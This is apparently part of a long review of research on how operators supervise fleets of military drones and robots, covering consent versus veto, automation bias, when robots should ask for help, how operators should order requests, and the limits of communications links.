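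The designers also have to decide in advance how long a vehicle may wait, and should not rely on the average. In the queue example, the average wait with six vehicles is 2.8 minutes, but 21% of requests wait more than five minutes. Suppose the commander requires the operator to start on at least 95% of requests within five minutes. With four vehicles, 8% of requests wait longer than that, and with three vehicles, 4% do. Under that rule, one person can supervise only three of these vehicles, although their fan-out is 5.

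## Whether supervisors of many vehicles still catch errors

An operator who starts on every request within five minutes can still give the wrong answer, for example by approving a strike on a truck without noticing that it is an ambulance. An operator who is busy with other aircraft may never see the proposal. In the queue example with six vehicles, 21% of requests waited more than five minutes. If every request were a proposal that took effect after five minutes unless the operator vetoed it, roughly a fifth would take effect before she had looked at them.

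Consent prevents this, but she can still approve a proposal without checking it. Experiments on whether operators do check have given conflicting results.

### Experiments on consent and veto

In a 2002 study by Heath Ruff and colleagues, volunteers supervised up to four simulated vehicles that had to find targets. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that people performed clearly better with consent than with veto or manual control. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, consent also produced the most trust and the best ratings of situation awareness (how well an operator understands what is going on).

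Ruff's group ran a second study in 2004. The 2007 survey cites both studies as evidence for consent, but Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that the second study found no difference. The evidence for consent therefore comes mainly from the 2002 study.

In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, twelve people supervised four aircraft through an easier and a harder half-hour session. Each person earned points for destroying the right targets and photographing the damage, and lost points for striking the wrong ones, flying into danger or returning late. In the easier session, the version of the planning software made no significant difference to scores. In the harder session, people with warnings and suggestions scored worst, while people with veto scored about the same as those with the two simplest versions.

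Cummings and Mitchell treated the version with suggestions as the closest match to consent, and concluded that consent had done worst. But the software in that version only suggested moving a target's deadline to spread out the work, and did not propose strikes for users to approve. The veto version fired the weapons and gave no advice about the schedule. Because the two versions automated different jobs, the experiment cannot show how people would have done if they had approved or vetoed the same strikes. It also only weakly supports the 2007 survey's claim that veto can improve performance, for which the survey cites a 2006 article by the same two researchers. In the harder session, people using the veto version did better only than those using the version with suggestions.

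The strikes on wrong targets are more useful evidence about whether operators catch errors. A chat message occasionally removed a target from the list, and an operator who missed the message could destroy something that was no longer a target. Each operator nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the easier session and three in the harder one, or 24 and 36 for the whole group. The group destroyed one cancelled target in the easier session (about 4% of the chances) and seven in the harder one (about 19%).

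People who could veto the software's firing made more of these mistakes than people with the plain timeline or the suggestions, although the difference was not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell saw this as a sign of automation bias, because the veto group had time to follow events but still let the software fire. However, people with the simplest version also made more of these mistakes, even though they fired every weapon themselves. Some of them had probably missed or forgotten the message.

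R. D. Dunlap's 2006 work on combat aircraft is better evidence that approval can become a habit. According to the 2007 survey, the aircraft proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept the plan, reject it or propose another. In one experiment, operators fell into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals" and destroyed more things that were not targets at the higher levels of automation. Requiring the operator's consent therefore did not prevent automation bias. The survey gives no figures for the wrong strikes, so the size of the effect is unclear.

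### Workload and reliability

Workload explains part of the disagreement. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the choice of software mattered only in the harder session. Requiring consent also adds to the workload, because the operator must answer every proposal. Porat and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which planning software for a mixed fleet revised its plans at three rates. Rapid revisions could overload the operator and worsen the overall result. An operator can therefore fall behind even when every proposal is sound. Workload's role in Ruff's result is less clear, because four vehicles in one task may keep a person much busier than four in another.

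Reliable software can also make operators check less. Suppose, to use invented figures, that two of the software's 100 proposals are wrong. An operator who approves them all is right 98 times. One who checks carefully might catch 80% of the wrong proposals but also reject 5% of the good ones. On average she would stop 1.6 wrong proposals and 4.9 good ones, so she would be right only about 95 times.

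Checking is still worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than about three times the harm of a missed target (4.9 / 1.6 ≈ 3.1). Most people would say that striking an ambulance does that much harm. But if an operator's commander judges her by speed or the number of targets she destroys, she has a reason to stop checking.

Some people keep checking the automation's work. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a US Air Force experiment in which volunteers planned routes for one or three simulated aircraft. The volunteers took longer when the automation did more of the work, because they spent time verifying an imperfect planning aid's proposals. Checking was sensible, but it used up the time the aid was meant to save.

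*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which volunteers answered messages while diagnosing faults with software that was occasionally wrong. The software improved their performance on both tasks, but about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis. An aid can therefore improve average performance and still lead people into particular mistakes.

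The studies may disagree because people check an aid they have seen fail and stop checking one that is nearly always right. That would fit the results for Dunlap's operators and the slow route planners. But the 2007 survey cites laboratory evidence that people tend to approve even an unreliable computer's recommendations. The studies used different tasks and measured success differently, so comparing them doesn't show whether reliability explains the disagreement.

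A commander who wants to keep the workload down might require approval for strikes but let the aircraft change their own routes. Ruff and Calhoun report a problem with such mixtures of automation levels. In one experiment, volunteers assigned new photographic tasks to the aircraft and then changed the routes to match. They finished both steps faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was much more automated. A second experiment with a heavier workload gave further evidence of mode errors, in which a person acts on a mistaken belief about how the automation is set. An operator used to approving strikes might likewise expect an aircraft to wait for her approval before leaving a convoy.

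### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The 2007 survey describes the case, citing a report by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command. (The survey dates the shootdowns to 2004, but the Army report is from 2003.) The system was in veto mode, and its operators had about 15 seconds to stop it from firing. The displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the operators lacked training in a very complex system.

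The survey attributes the shootdowns to automation bias. That is plausible, but the other faults could have caused them without it. An operator with an incorrect display may have nothing reliable to check a recommendation against. She would have 15 seconds to notice the warning, doubt the computer, find other evidence and stop the launch. Time pressure also makes skilled people less accurate. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which airplane pilots who were short of time decided faster but made more mistakes, because they relied on the most obvious information and ignored the rest.

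If the battery had needed the operators' consent to fire, it would have held its fire while they hesitated, but if they had believed the display, they would have approved the launch and the three people would probably have died anyway. Requiring consent would also have slowed the battery's response to real missiles, and a crew that hesitated too long might have let one through.

The shootdowns are good evidence that a 15-second veto is a weak safeguard when the displays are poor and the crew lacks training, but much weaker evidence against a veto when the displays are accurate and the crew has several minutes to use them. Changing only the operating mode would not have improved the displays or the training.

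### Overload, quiet watches and sudden takeovers

To stop a wrong strike in time, an operator has to know what an aircraft is about to do as well as what it is doing now. Researchers divide situation awareness into noticing events, understanding them and predicting what will happen next. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the veto group had fewer commands to give and more time to watch. They answered questions about current events best, though the difference between versions was only marginally significant, but they were no better than the others at predicting what would happen next.

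In the harder session, some operators became so overloaded that they lost track of the mission. One of them concentrated on two aircraft at a time. He missed three targets, and one aircraft strayed slightly into a dangerous area. Another tried to manage all four at once and took nearly five minutes to notice that one was circling at a target. He missed six targets, sent an aircraft through a dangerous area, and eventually ordered two of the four home. Ignoring part of the fleet for a while can therefore be a good strategy, provided those aircraft can safely wait. That may not be the case under veto, where an aircraft acts unless its operator stops it, because it may fire a weapon while the operator is ignoring it.

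Long, quiet watches cause a different problem. Chen and colleagues warn that when the machine makes all the decisions, supervision becomes a vigilance task, a long wait for rare events, and people grow complacent. If an operator receives two proposals an hour and one in 50 is wrong, she will see a wrong one about every 25 hours, or roughly every three eight-hour shifts. By then she may have approved dozens of good proposals in a row.

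Software can take over some of the monitoring. Porat and colleagues had five experienced military operators monitor the health of five simulated aircraft with a paper checklist. For each aircraft, the operators compared thirteen readings with the permitted values, and they could see only one aircraft's readings at a time. Each check took about five minutes, so a full round took about 25 minutes. A fault that appeared just after an aircraft was checked could go unnoticed for most of that time.

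The researchers then added warnings in orange and red, and later a graph of how a reading had changed. They concluded that an experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 aircraft with moderate automation. The same five people took part in each stage, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Such warnings also work only for faults that engineers can define in advance, such as an overheating engine. They would not show that the software had mistaken an ambulance for a military truck.

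When a warning appears, the operator may have to take over at short notice. Draper and colleagues argued that people who rely almost entirely on automation lose their skills over time, and that an abnormal situation will then overload them. Manzey's experiment supports part of this argument, since people who had worked with the highest level of automation did worse when they had to return to diagnosing faults by hand. Chen and colleagues report that Manzey's team therefore recommended medium levels of automation for jobs that require people to keep their manual skills.

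Even a skilled operator needs time to work out where the aircraft is and what is around it. Ruff and Calhoun describe a display that helps with this when an operator switches from one aircraft's camera to another's. The display pulls back to a computer-generated view from about 12,000 feet above the second aircraft, then moves in to that aircraft's camera. The fully automatic version took 7.5 seconds. People made better decisions about where to point the new camera after such a transition, despite the wait. The results also favoured letting the operator control the view from above. A 7.5-second delay hardly matters when a drone is circling over a road, but it is half the time the Patriot operators had.

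### Displays that explain a proposal

Ruff and Calhoun concluded that an operator could check a proposal faster if the display showed the reasons for it. They based this on the experiment in which people spent so long verifying routes. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Stubbs and others in which people worked with exploration robots. Some participants had help from a software agent, a "robot proxy", which assisted with planning and supervised the less capable robots. These participants performed better and understood more accurately what the robots could do. But the proxy also did some of the work, so their better performance may not have come from better understanding.

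More information can also make people perform worse. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, examined why suggestions had worked so badly in the experiment with four aircraft. The display drew attention to busy periods by dimming the rest of the schedule. Its predictions were more reliable five minutes ahead than fifteen, but it showed them all the same way. Busy operators treated all the predictions as equally likely and kept asking for delays to prevent problems that might never happen.

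The display also recommended delaying a target without showing what else the delay would affect, so operators could not easily tell when solving one conflict would create another. Cummings and colleagues therefore added a small diagram beside each aircraft's timeline, with triangles showing how many targets had a scheduling problem and how important those targets were. Operators could tick a box to see how a delay would change that aircraft's schedule before requesting it.

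Cummings and colleagues ran two experiments, with mixed results. People did better with displays that gave recommendations about a particular part of the schedule than with displays that summarised all of it. The researchers suspected that the summaries gave operators too much to take in. A narrow explanation may therefore be more useful, such as what will happen to one aircraft if the operator approves a particular change.

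An explanation can also repeat the mistake behind the machine's proposal. If the software misidentifies a picture of an ambulance as a military truck, its explanation may cite the vehicle's shape and size, and the operator may find this convincing. To catch the error, she needs to see the picture itself or get information from another source. An experiment on explanations should therefore include wrong proposals with plausible reasons and count how many people reject them. Asking people whether the explanations were helpful would not show whether they catch such errors.

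### How to test whether approval adds scrutiny

Researchers could test this by planting known errors among the proposals. The evidence against each wrong proposal would have to be visible to a careful operator, as the cancelled targets were in Cummings and Mitchell's chat window. The main measure would be how often operators approve right proposals and how often they approve wrong ones. An operator who approves 95% of the right proposals adds very little if they also approve 90% of the wrong ones, but is a real safeguard if they approve only 20%.

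One group of operators should work under consent and another under veto, with the same proposals, displays and time. A third should judge the same pictures without seeing the machine's recommendations. If the third group recognises 80% of the errors and the consent group stops only 40%, the recommendations are probably causing operators to miss half the errors they could have found. Researchers should vary the workload and the share of wrong proposals separately, since either might explain why the earlier studies disagree. They should also count the good proposals that operators reject or answer too late, because an operator could stop every error by rejecting everything.

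Such a test would have to be large. If one group misses 20% of the errors and another misses 40%, the standard formula gives about 80 planted errors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Researchers would need more than that because whether a person catches one error is not independent of whether they catch another. In the harder session of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, each version of the software had only three users and nominally nine cancelled targets.

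If one proposal in fifty is wrong, 80 errors require 4,000 proposals. At twelve proposals an hour, that takes each group about 333 hours, or nearly 17 hours per operator in a group of twenty. Making errors more common would shorten the test, but operators would then learn to expect mistakes and would probably check more carefully than they would when errors are rare.

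## Whether robots ask at the right moment, and who is answered first

An operator who gets a hundred proposals, two of them wrong, will probably stop checking them closely. If the robot instead asked her to check only the ten it was least sure of, and both wrong ones were among them, one in five would be wrong. So a robot that asks at the right moment can help its operator catch errors as well as save her time.

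A robot may ask for help when it would have managed alone or when the operator cannot help, which takes up her attention needlessly. It may also fail to ask when it needs help, and then it stays stuck or moves confidently in the wrong direction.

Needless requests easily outnumber useful ones, because robots rarely need help. Suppose a robot checks itself every ten seconds and needs help at one check in a hundred. Its software recognises 90% of these cases but raises a false alarm at 5% of the other checks. In an hour the robot sends about 21 requests, of which only three are useful. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce the total to about seven, nearly half of them useful. Requests that a robot should have sent but didn't are harder to study, because a log lists only those it sent.

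### Fixed triggers

The simplest robots ask for help when a measurement stays past a limit for a set time. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used two such triggers for a robot exploring unknown ground. The robot sent one alert if it moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, and another if the area it had explored did not grow for 10 seconds.

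These alerts are easy to understand, but they can come when no help is needed or come too late. A robot going back through a known passage to reach a new one explores nothing new for ten seconds, so it sends a needless alert. A robot moving quickly into a dead end keeps covering new ground, so it sends no alert until it gets there. Longer time limits would prevent some needless alerts but delay the useful ones. The triggers also don't depend on whether a person could help with the problem.

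### Asking when the robot is unsure

A robot can instead ask when it is unsure what to do. Navigation and planning software often gives each possible action a score that looks like a probability, and a designer could make the robot ask whenever its best action scores below 0.7. But neural networks are often overconfident, so actions that score 0.7 may be right much less than 70% of the time.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that deals with this by testing the scores on cases where somebody knows the right answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Suppose someone tells such a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model proposes four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the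 model gives each of the five a score. The method then works as follows:

1. The researchers collect 400 example situations and mark the right action in each.
2. For each example, they subtract the right action's score from 1. A high result means the model thought the right action unlikely.
3. They sort the 400 results from lowest to highest. For a success rate of 85%, they take the 341st as the cut-off, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85.
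4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose result is no higher than the cut-off.
5. If exactly one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.3. It acts if the plastic bowl scores 0.8 and the metal one 0.1, but asks if they score 0.5 and 0.35.

The 85% holds because a new situation from the same mix as the examples is equally likely to land at any of the 401 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of landing at or below the cut-off, in which case the robot has kept the right action. The scores themselves can be poor. (Ren and colleagues actually set a slightly stricter cut-off, to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

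The method controls how often the robot ends up with the right action, but not how often it has to ask. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of the trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of them and at 58% of the steps. A simpler method that Ren and colleagues adjusted to plan equally well asked at 72% of the steps. In another test, they replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards certain answer letters. The robot still met its target, but it asked in 86% of cases instead of 67%. A robot with a weak model can therefore still reach its target success rate by asking the operator for help more often.

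The promise also depends on the operator answering correctly. It would not have held with the tired volunteers in Fong's study, who gave whatever answer would keep the robot quiet.

### Long routes and unfamiliar buildings

Small error rates add up over a long task. If the robot keeps the right action among its options at 90% of steps, and the steps are independent, it does so at all ten steps of a task only 35% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks, using the lowest score the model gave to a right action in each task. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) did something similar for simulated robots that followed written directions through photographed buildings, on routes of varying length.

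The tests covered six combinations of navigation program and dataset. The target was to keep the right action among the robot's possible actions at 90% of steps. The standard method, which calibrates on single steps, missed this target in five combinations, while the new method exceeded it in all six. However, the new method made one program keep an average of 6.7 possible actions per step instead of 2.6, and a robot that keeps more actions has more reason to ask for help.

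The stricter statistical guarantee, that the robot keeps the right action at every step of a route, held almost exactly when the examples and the test routes came from the same pool. In buildings the robots had not seen before, it held for only one of the six combinations. This is a serious weakness for military robots, which often work in unfamiliar places and against an enemy who changes tactics.

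Feliren and colleagues also measured what asking achieves. One program completed 71.2% of its routes alone.

| How often the robot asked | Routes completed | Extra routes per extra point of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% | |
| 6.4% | 76.9% | 0.9 points |
| 32.3% | 91.1% | 0.5 points |
| 68.7% | 98.8% | 0.2 points |

The first requests helped most, so an operator with many robots might do best to let each robot ask only when it is least certain. However, the helper was a program that knew the whole map and never made a mistake. A person looking at an unfamiliar corridor through a camera would help less.

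In robots that turn pictures and instructions directly into movements, uncertainty may build up gradually. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes software that tracks this uncertainty over time and learns when the robot should ask for help. The software worked most reliably when its training data had detailed labels. The researchers found conformal prediction useful for diagnosis, but concluded that these robots need methods designed for actions that unfold over time.

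A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure won't ask when it is confident but wrong, however good the estimate is. Like the fixed threshold in the earlier calculation, this rule also does not account for whether a person would do better.

### A policy learned from past interventions

Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the Australian research agency CSIRO, trained a robot to take into account both how well it was doing and whether intervention was likely to help. They used records of 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like surroundings, where people could set waypoints to get a struggling robot moving again. The records came from an earlier experiment with novices and experts, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). The researchers added interventions generated by a model of how the two groups behave.

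The robot's software uses the last 100 moments of the robot's history, including its speed, movements, area explored, time since its last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. It estimates the long-term value of asking for help now and of carrying on, and chooses the option with the higher value. It was also trained to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with help.

The training method was reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that earn more points. At each moment the robot earned 1 point for exploring new ground and lost 1 for exploring none. The points for an alert depended on what came next:

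| What happened after the alert | Points |
|---|---|
| A person helped and the explored area grew | 6 to 11, depending on how much |
| A person helped but the area did not grow | −1 |
| Nobody helped and the robot made progress anyway | −1 |
| Nobody helped and the robot stayed stuck | +1 |

A robot could earn the large reward even if it would have recovered without help, which might encourage needless requests. Jiang and colleagues therefore replayed each of 40 situations in simulation with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so the interventions were useful on average, though some may not have been.

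In simulated missions on new maps, the learned policy explored 232 square metres with expert-like helpers and 217 with novice-like ones, compared with 199 and 190 for fixed triggers. A much simpler rule, which an engineer could explain to an operator in one sentence, asked for help when predicted progress without help was low and the predicted benefit of help was not. It reached 219 and 205, nearly 60% of the learned policy's improvement over fixed triggers.

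### Twenty people and a walking robot

Jiang and colleagues then tested the learned policy outdoors on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Twenty people each supervised it for three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed triggers and one with the learned policy. They watched the robot's progress on a map and could set a waypoint if they thought it needed help. Throughout each session, they also had to accept or reject the robot's labels for pictures of objects it had detected.

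| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed triggers | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Successful alerts | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, people explored significantly more ground than in either of the other sessions and reported a significantly lower workload. Trust and recovery time did not differ significantly, and people rated the two kinds of alert as almost equally useful. They said alerts helped most when they were busy with the pictures.

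Multiplying the averages suggests that the fixed triggers produced roughly eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts per session, while the learned policy produced about seven and four. The robot mostly sent fewer unsuccessful alerts and did not get more useful help, though the remaining alerts may have come at better moments.

The success rate slightly overstates the learned policy's advantage, though. An alert counted as successful if a person intervened and the robot then explored new ground before the next alert or the end of the session. Alerts came about every 35 seconds with the fixed triggers and every 56 seconds with the learned policy, so the robot had more time to explore new ground after each of the learned policy's alerts. The difference in explored area is the stronger result because it does not have this problem.

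The study has other limits. Most of the twenty participants were novices, and each worked with only one robot in one environment. The outdoor test did not include the simpler rule from the simulations, which might have done about as well. The logs were also not enough to compare different types of failure reliably. A policy that sends fewer alerts could be missing some dangerous situations, and the average area explored might not show it.

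### When several robots ask at once

With one robot, a needless alert takes a few seconds of the operator's time. If six robots each sent alerts at the learned policy's rate, she would get one about every nine seconds, or every six seconds with fixed triggers. No operator could examine a robot's situation and set a sensible waypoint that fast, so even the learned policy would need to ask much less often in a fleet.

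The operator also has to notice each request among the others. *Attune* (2026) points out that designers have little evidence on how a robot should behave to catch, hold or release a supervisor's attention. In the study, people watched several robots while their eye movements were recorded, then explained what had drawn their gaze. The patterns varied, so a signal that works for one operator may not work for another.

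Some teams separate the job of spotting robots that need attention from the job of controlling them. *HELP* (2026) describes a system like this for training robots in tasks such as inserting test tubes. A floor operator watches the robots on site and resets them. When the floor operator or a predictive program decides that a robot needs a takeover, the system sends the robot's camera picture to a second operator, who controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset. The second operator can then concentrate on takeovers, but the team needs two people.

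A team with two operators also needs a way to decide who handles each problem. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), ten pairs of people helped a nursing robot, with one partner beside it and the other at a screen elsewhere. They finished significantly faster when software chose who handled each failure than when the robot alternated between them.

### First come, shortest first or most valuable first

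When several requests are waiting, an operator can reduce the total work lost by answering the shortest one first instead of following the order of arrival. Suppose three robots stop almost together, and their problems take six minutes, one minute and two minutes to solve. If the operator answers them in that order, the robots start again after 6, 7 and 9 minutes, a total of 22 minutes of lost work. If the operator takes the shortest problem first, they start again after 1, 3 and 9 minutes, and the total falls to 13.

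Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, proposed a rule for the order in which an operator answers robots, meant to get them working by themselves again sooner. In simulations, robots surveyed an area much faster under this rule than when the operator answered them in order of arrival. They also had less downtime than under other standard methods.

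Mau found that the largest useful team is never smaller than the fan-out and can be larger when times vary. This is consistent with the queue example, where a fleet well above the fan-out kept more vehicles working but made waits much longer.

Taking the shortest problem first ignores how much each robot matters. Suppose the robot with the six-minute problem is watching an ambush, and each minute of its time is worth ten of another robot's. The shortest-first order now loses 10 × 9 + 1 + 3 = 94 weighted minutes, while helping the important robot first loses 10 × 6 + 7 + 9 = 76. The standard solution is to divide each robot's value per minute by the time its problem takes, and start with the robot that has the highest result.

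That solution assumes that all the requests have arrived and that the operator knows how long each will take. Planning ahead for a whole mission is much harder. Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022), in *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, studied robots that could do every task alone but did some faster with help. They proved that scheduling this help so that the last robot finishes as early as possible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their exact method took about 8 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each and nearly 5 minutes for three robots with fifteen each, so they also developed a faster approximate method, which repeatedly gives help to the robot that would finish last. Both methods require every task's duration in advance, which is reasonable in a factory but not on a battlefield.

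### An index for each robot

Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, looked for a rule that would also work when future events are uncertain. They modelled delivery robots crossing a city from waypoint to waypoint. At each step, a robot may move on, stay where it is or develop a fault, which leaves it stuck until an operator helps. An operator can also help a robot that is still running, for example to get it through a crowd.

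A robot with seven tasks has 15 possible states, because it can be working normally or stuck on each task, or finished. Ten such robots have about 577 billion combinations of states, far too many to calculate the best choice for each. The researchers therefore treated the problem as a "restless bandit", named after the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits. "Restless" means that the machines, like the robots, keep changing while nobody is attending to them.

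The method reduces the large problem to many small ones:

1. Take one robot by itself and pretend that it has to pay a fee for every minute of the operator's time.
2. For each state the robot can be in, work out whether help would be worth the fee, including its effect on the rest of the trip.
3. Find the fee at which getting help and going without are equally good. This is the robot's index in that state.
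4. Repeat this for every robot, and store the results.
5. During the mission, look up each robot's current index and help the robot with the highest one. If there are three operators, they help the top three. Robots with an index of zero or less get no help.

Suppose freeing one robot would save 20 points of delay and take five minutes, while freeing another would save 12 points and take two. If we ignore later events, freeing the first saves up to 4 points per minute of help and freeing the second saves up to 6, so the operator should free the second robot first. A running robot that is about to enter a difficult junction may have a higher index than either stuck robot if a minute of help now would prevent a long breakdown.

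The index only makes sense if a robot that should go without help at one fee should also do so at any higher fee. Dahiya and colleagues proved that this condition always holds when an operator can drive a stuck robot straight to its next waypoint. When the operator has to reset the robot first, it holds as long as faults are not too frequent and resets succeed often enough. They also generated 1,000 random cases at each of three settings, and between 940 and 999 cases per setting met the condition.

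In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index rule cost at most 13% more than the best possible policy. (The cost counted the robots' travel time, with extra charges for being stuck and for using an operator.) With larger fleets, the researchers could no longer calculate the best policy, so they compared the index with simpler rules:

| Rule | Whom the operator helps | Place by cost |
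|---|---|---|
| Index | The robot for which a minute of help is worth the highest fee | 1 |
| Greatest benefit | The robot that gains most from help now, if the operator's time were free | 2 |
| Looking one or two steps ahead | The robot that looks best if nobody gets help afterwards | 3 |
| Reactive | Any stuck robot, chosen at random | 4 |

The index was also quick to use. With nine robots and three operators, choosing took less than two millionths of a second once the indices had been computed, while looking two steps ahead took about a minute.

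These results show that the rule works well when its assumptions are true, because the simulated robots followed the same probabilities that Dahiya and colleagues had used to calculate the indices. An army would have to estimate those probabilities, and they would change with the terrain and the enemy. All operators in the model are also equally good and lose no time when they switch robots, but in the queue example, losing half a minute per switch lowered the number of working vehicles. The rule also requires information about which robots are stuck, so missing requests are a problem here too. Under every rule, the cost per robot rose with the number of robots per operator, so none of them made up for a shortage of operators.

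### Looking for the answer while waiting

Dahiya's stuck robots can only wait, but a real robot might solve its own problem while it waits. A ground robot that has asked about tall grass could look for a way round it and withdraw its question if it finds one. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analysed this kind of choice for software agents that all carry out office tasks, such as purchases, for one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or do other parts of its task first.

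An agent with nothing else to do should keep searching while it waits for an answer as long as

q × (h + w / a) > c

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, h the cost of the person's time for an answer, w the cost of each period of delay, a the chance that the person is available in a given period, and c the cost of a search. With h and w both 1, a at 0.5 and c at 0.1, another search is worthwhile if it has more than a one in thirty chance of success. Each failure makes success less likely, and in one example of theirs the agent should give up after five.

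A robot that has other work may do better to ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. A drone with more ground to map should perhaps ask about a doubtful vehicle at once and keep mapping, while a drone with nothing else to do might first take another look. In one of the paper's examples, the chance that the person had to answer rose from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work was added. The best policy may therefore involve more requests, so a low number of requests does not by itself show that a robot asks well.

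Wang and colleagues also showed that scoring each agent separately cannot always identify the best question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent but has a 75% chance of being resolved without help, while task B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a task C, which cannot be resolved without help, the person should start with B, because A will probably be resolved in the meantime and the person can then turn to C. Starting with A would be only about 4% worse. Dahiya's index also scores each robot separately, so it could make similar mistakes with robots that can free themselves.

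The researchers proposed a rule that calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing one person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it performed on average only 0.07% worse than the best possible policy and about 1% better than a version that ignored these delays. In separate simulations, the improvement was 2% with four tasks and 12% with 48. It came mainly from making agents search more and ask less, because an agent that finds its own answer leaves the person free to help the others. With 48 tasks, the person answered about five fewer questions.

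They also tried the rule with real language-model agents choosing suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, it cost an average of 11% less than the simpler version, though savings varied widely across the ten cases. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two cost the same. The "person" was a script that always gave the right answer, and in their model a successful search is always right too. A robot could wrongly conclude that it has found a safe way through the grass, and nobody would check if it withdrew its question.

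### The missing trial

None of these studies combined several robots, trained operators and real failures. Jiang and colleagues used real people and one real robot at a time, and they name fleets that compete for an operator's attention as future work. The studies of who should be answered first used many robots or agents, but the help was simulated or scripted.

A useful trial would give trained operators six or more robots on difficult ground and let the robots break down naturally. Each operator would work with fixed triggers and with a learned policy, and under each would answer requests both in order of arrival and by index. This would show whether better timing and better ordering help separately or only together. If the learned policy prevents enough needless requests that two robots rarely wait at once, the order will hardly matter, and operators would find a simple queue easier to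 understand.

Afterwards, reviewers who do not know which method was in use should watch the recordings of every robot and mark each moment when it needed help. Comparing these marks with the robots' requests would finally show how many times a robot needed help but did not ask. The trial should also record how long the most urgent requests went unanswered.

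## What the communications link can carry and what happens when it fails

A help request can also go unanswered because it never reaches the operator. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, halted the work of US Navy drone boats and left them drifting off California, as Jeans reported in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* reports that the interruption affected two dozen boats and lasted nearly an hour.

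When designers divide work between a vehicle and its operator, they also decide what the communications link will carry. Whether it can do so depends on its capacity (how much data it carries per second), its delay, its reliability and how easily an enemy can detect it. Different tasks become impossible for a distant operator depending on which of these is weak.

| Weakness | What it rules out | What the operator can still do |
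|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | Watching live video from many vehicles | Send commands, read position reports, look at single pictures |
| Long delay | Keeping an aircraft stable or driving fast by hand | Send routes, make decisions that can wait |
| Low reliability | Anything that must happen at an exact moment, such as avoiding a collision | Set goals and limits in advance |
| Easy detection | Steering or watching continuously near an enemy | Exchange short messages now and then |

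### Capacity and the cost of video

In 2005 the National Research Council put the usual rate for command data at a few hundred kilobits a second. The standard American data link for pictures sent them down from the aircraft at 10.71, 137 or 274 megabits a second, and only the lowest rate was secure. Its channel for messages up to the aircraft carried 0.2 megabits a second, but it was secure and resistant to jamming. An operator could therefore protect her commands much more easily than the pictures she based them on.

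When the link has too little capacity, the operator sees the scene as if through a keyhole, which Draper and colleagues warned could lead to worse decisions. Low capacity can also make driving harder. *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a 2017 NASA review by Hooey, Kaber and colleagues, cites an experiment in which people took longer to steer a vehicle, and found it more work, when the video dropped to between two and four frames a second.

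The US Army hoped that more autonomous robots would need less communications capacity. "The more autonomy you have, the less communications you need," Ted Maciuba, an Army robotics official, said in Breaking Defense's *Army robotics official* (2022). The robots would send what they classified as important in a short burst instead of streaming video. Soldiers would see small pictures of these finds on a map.

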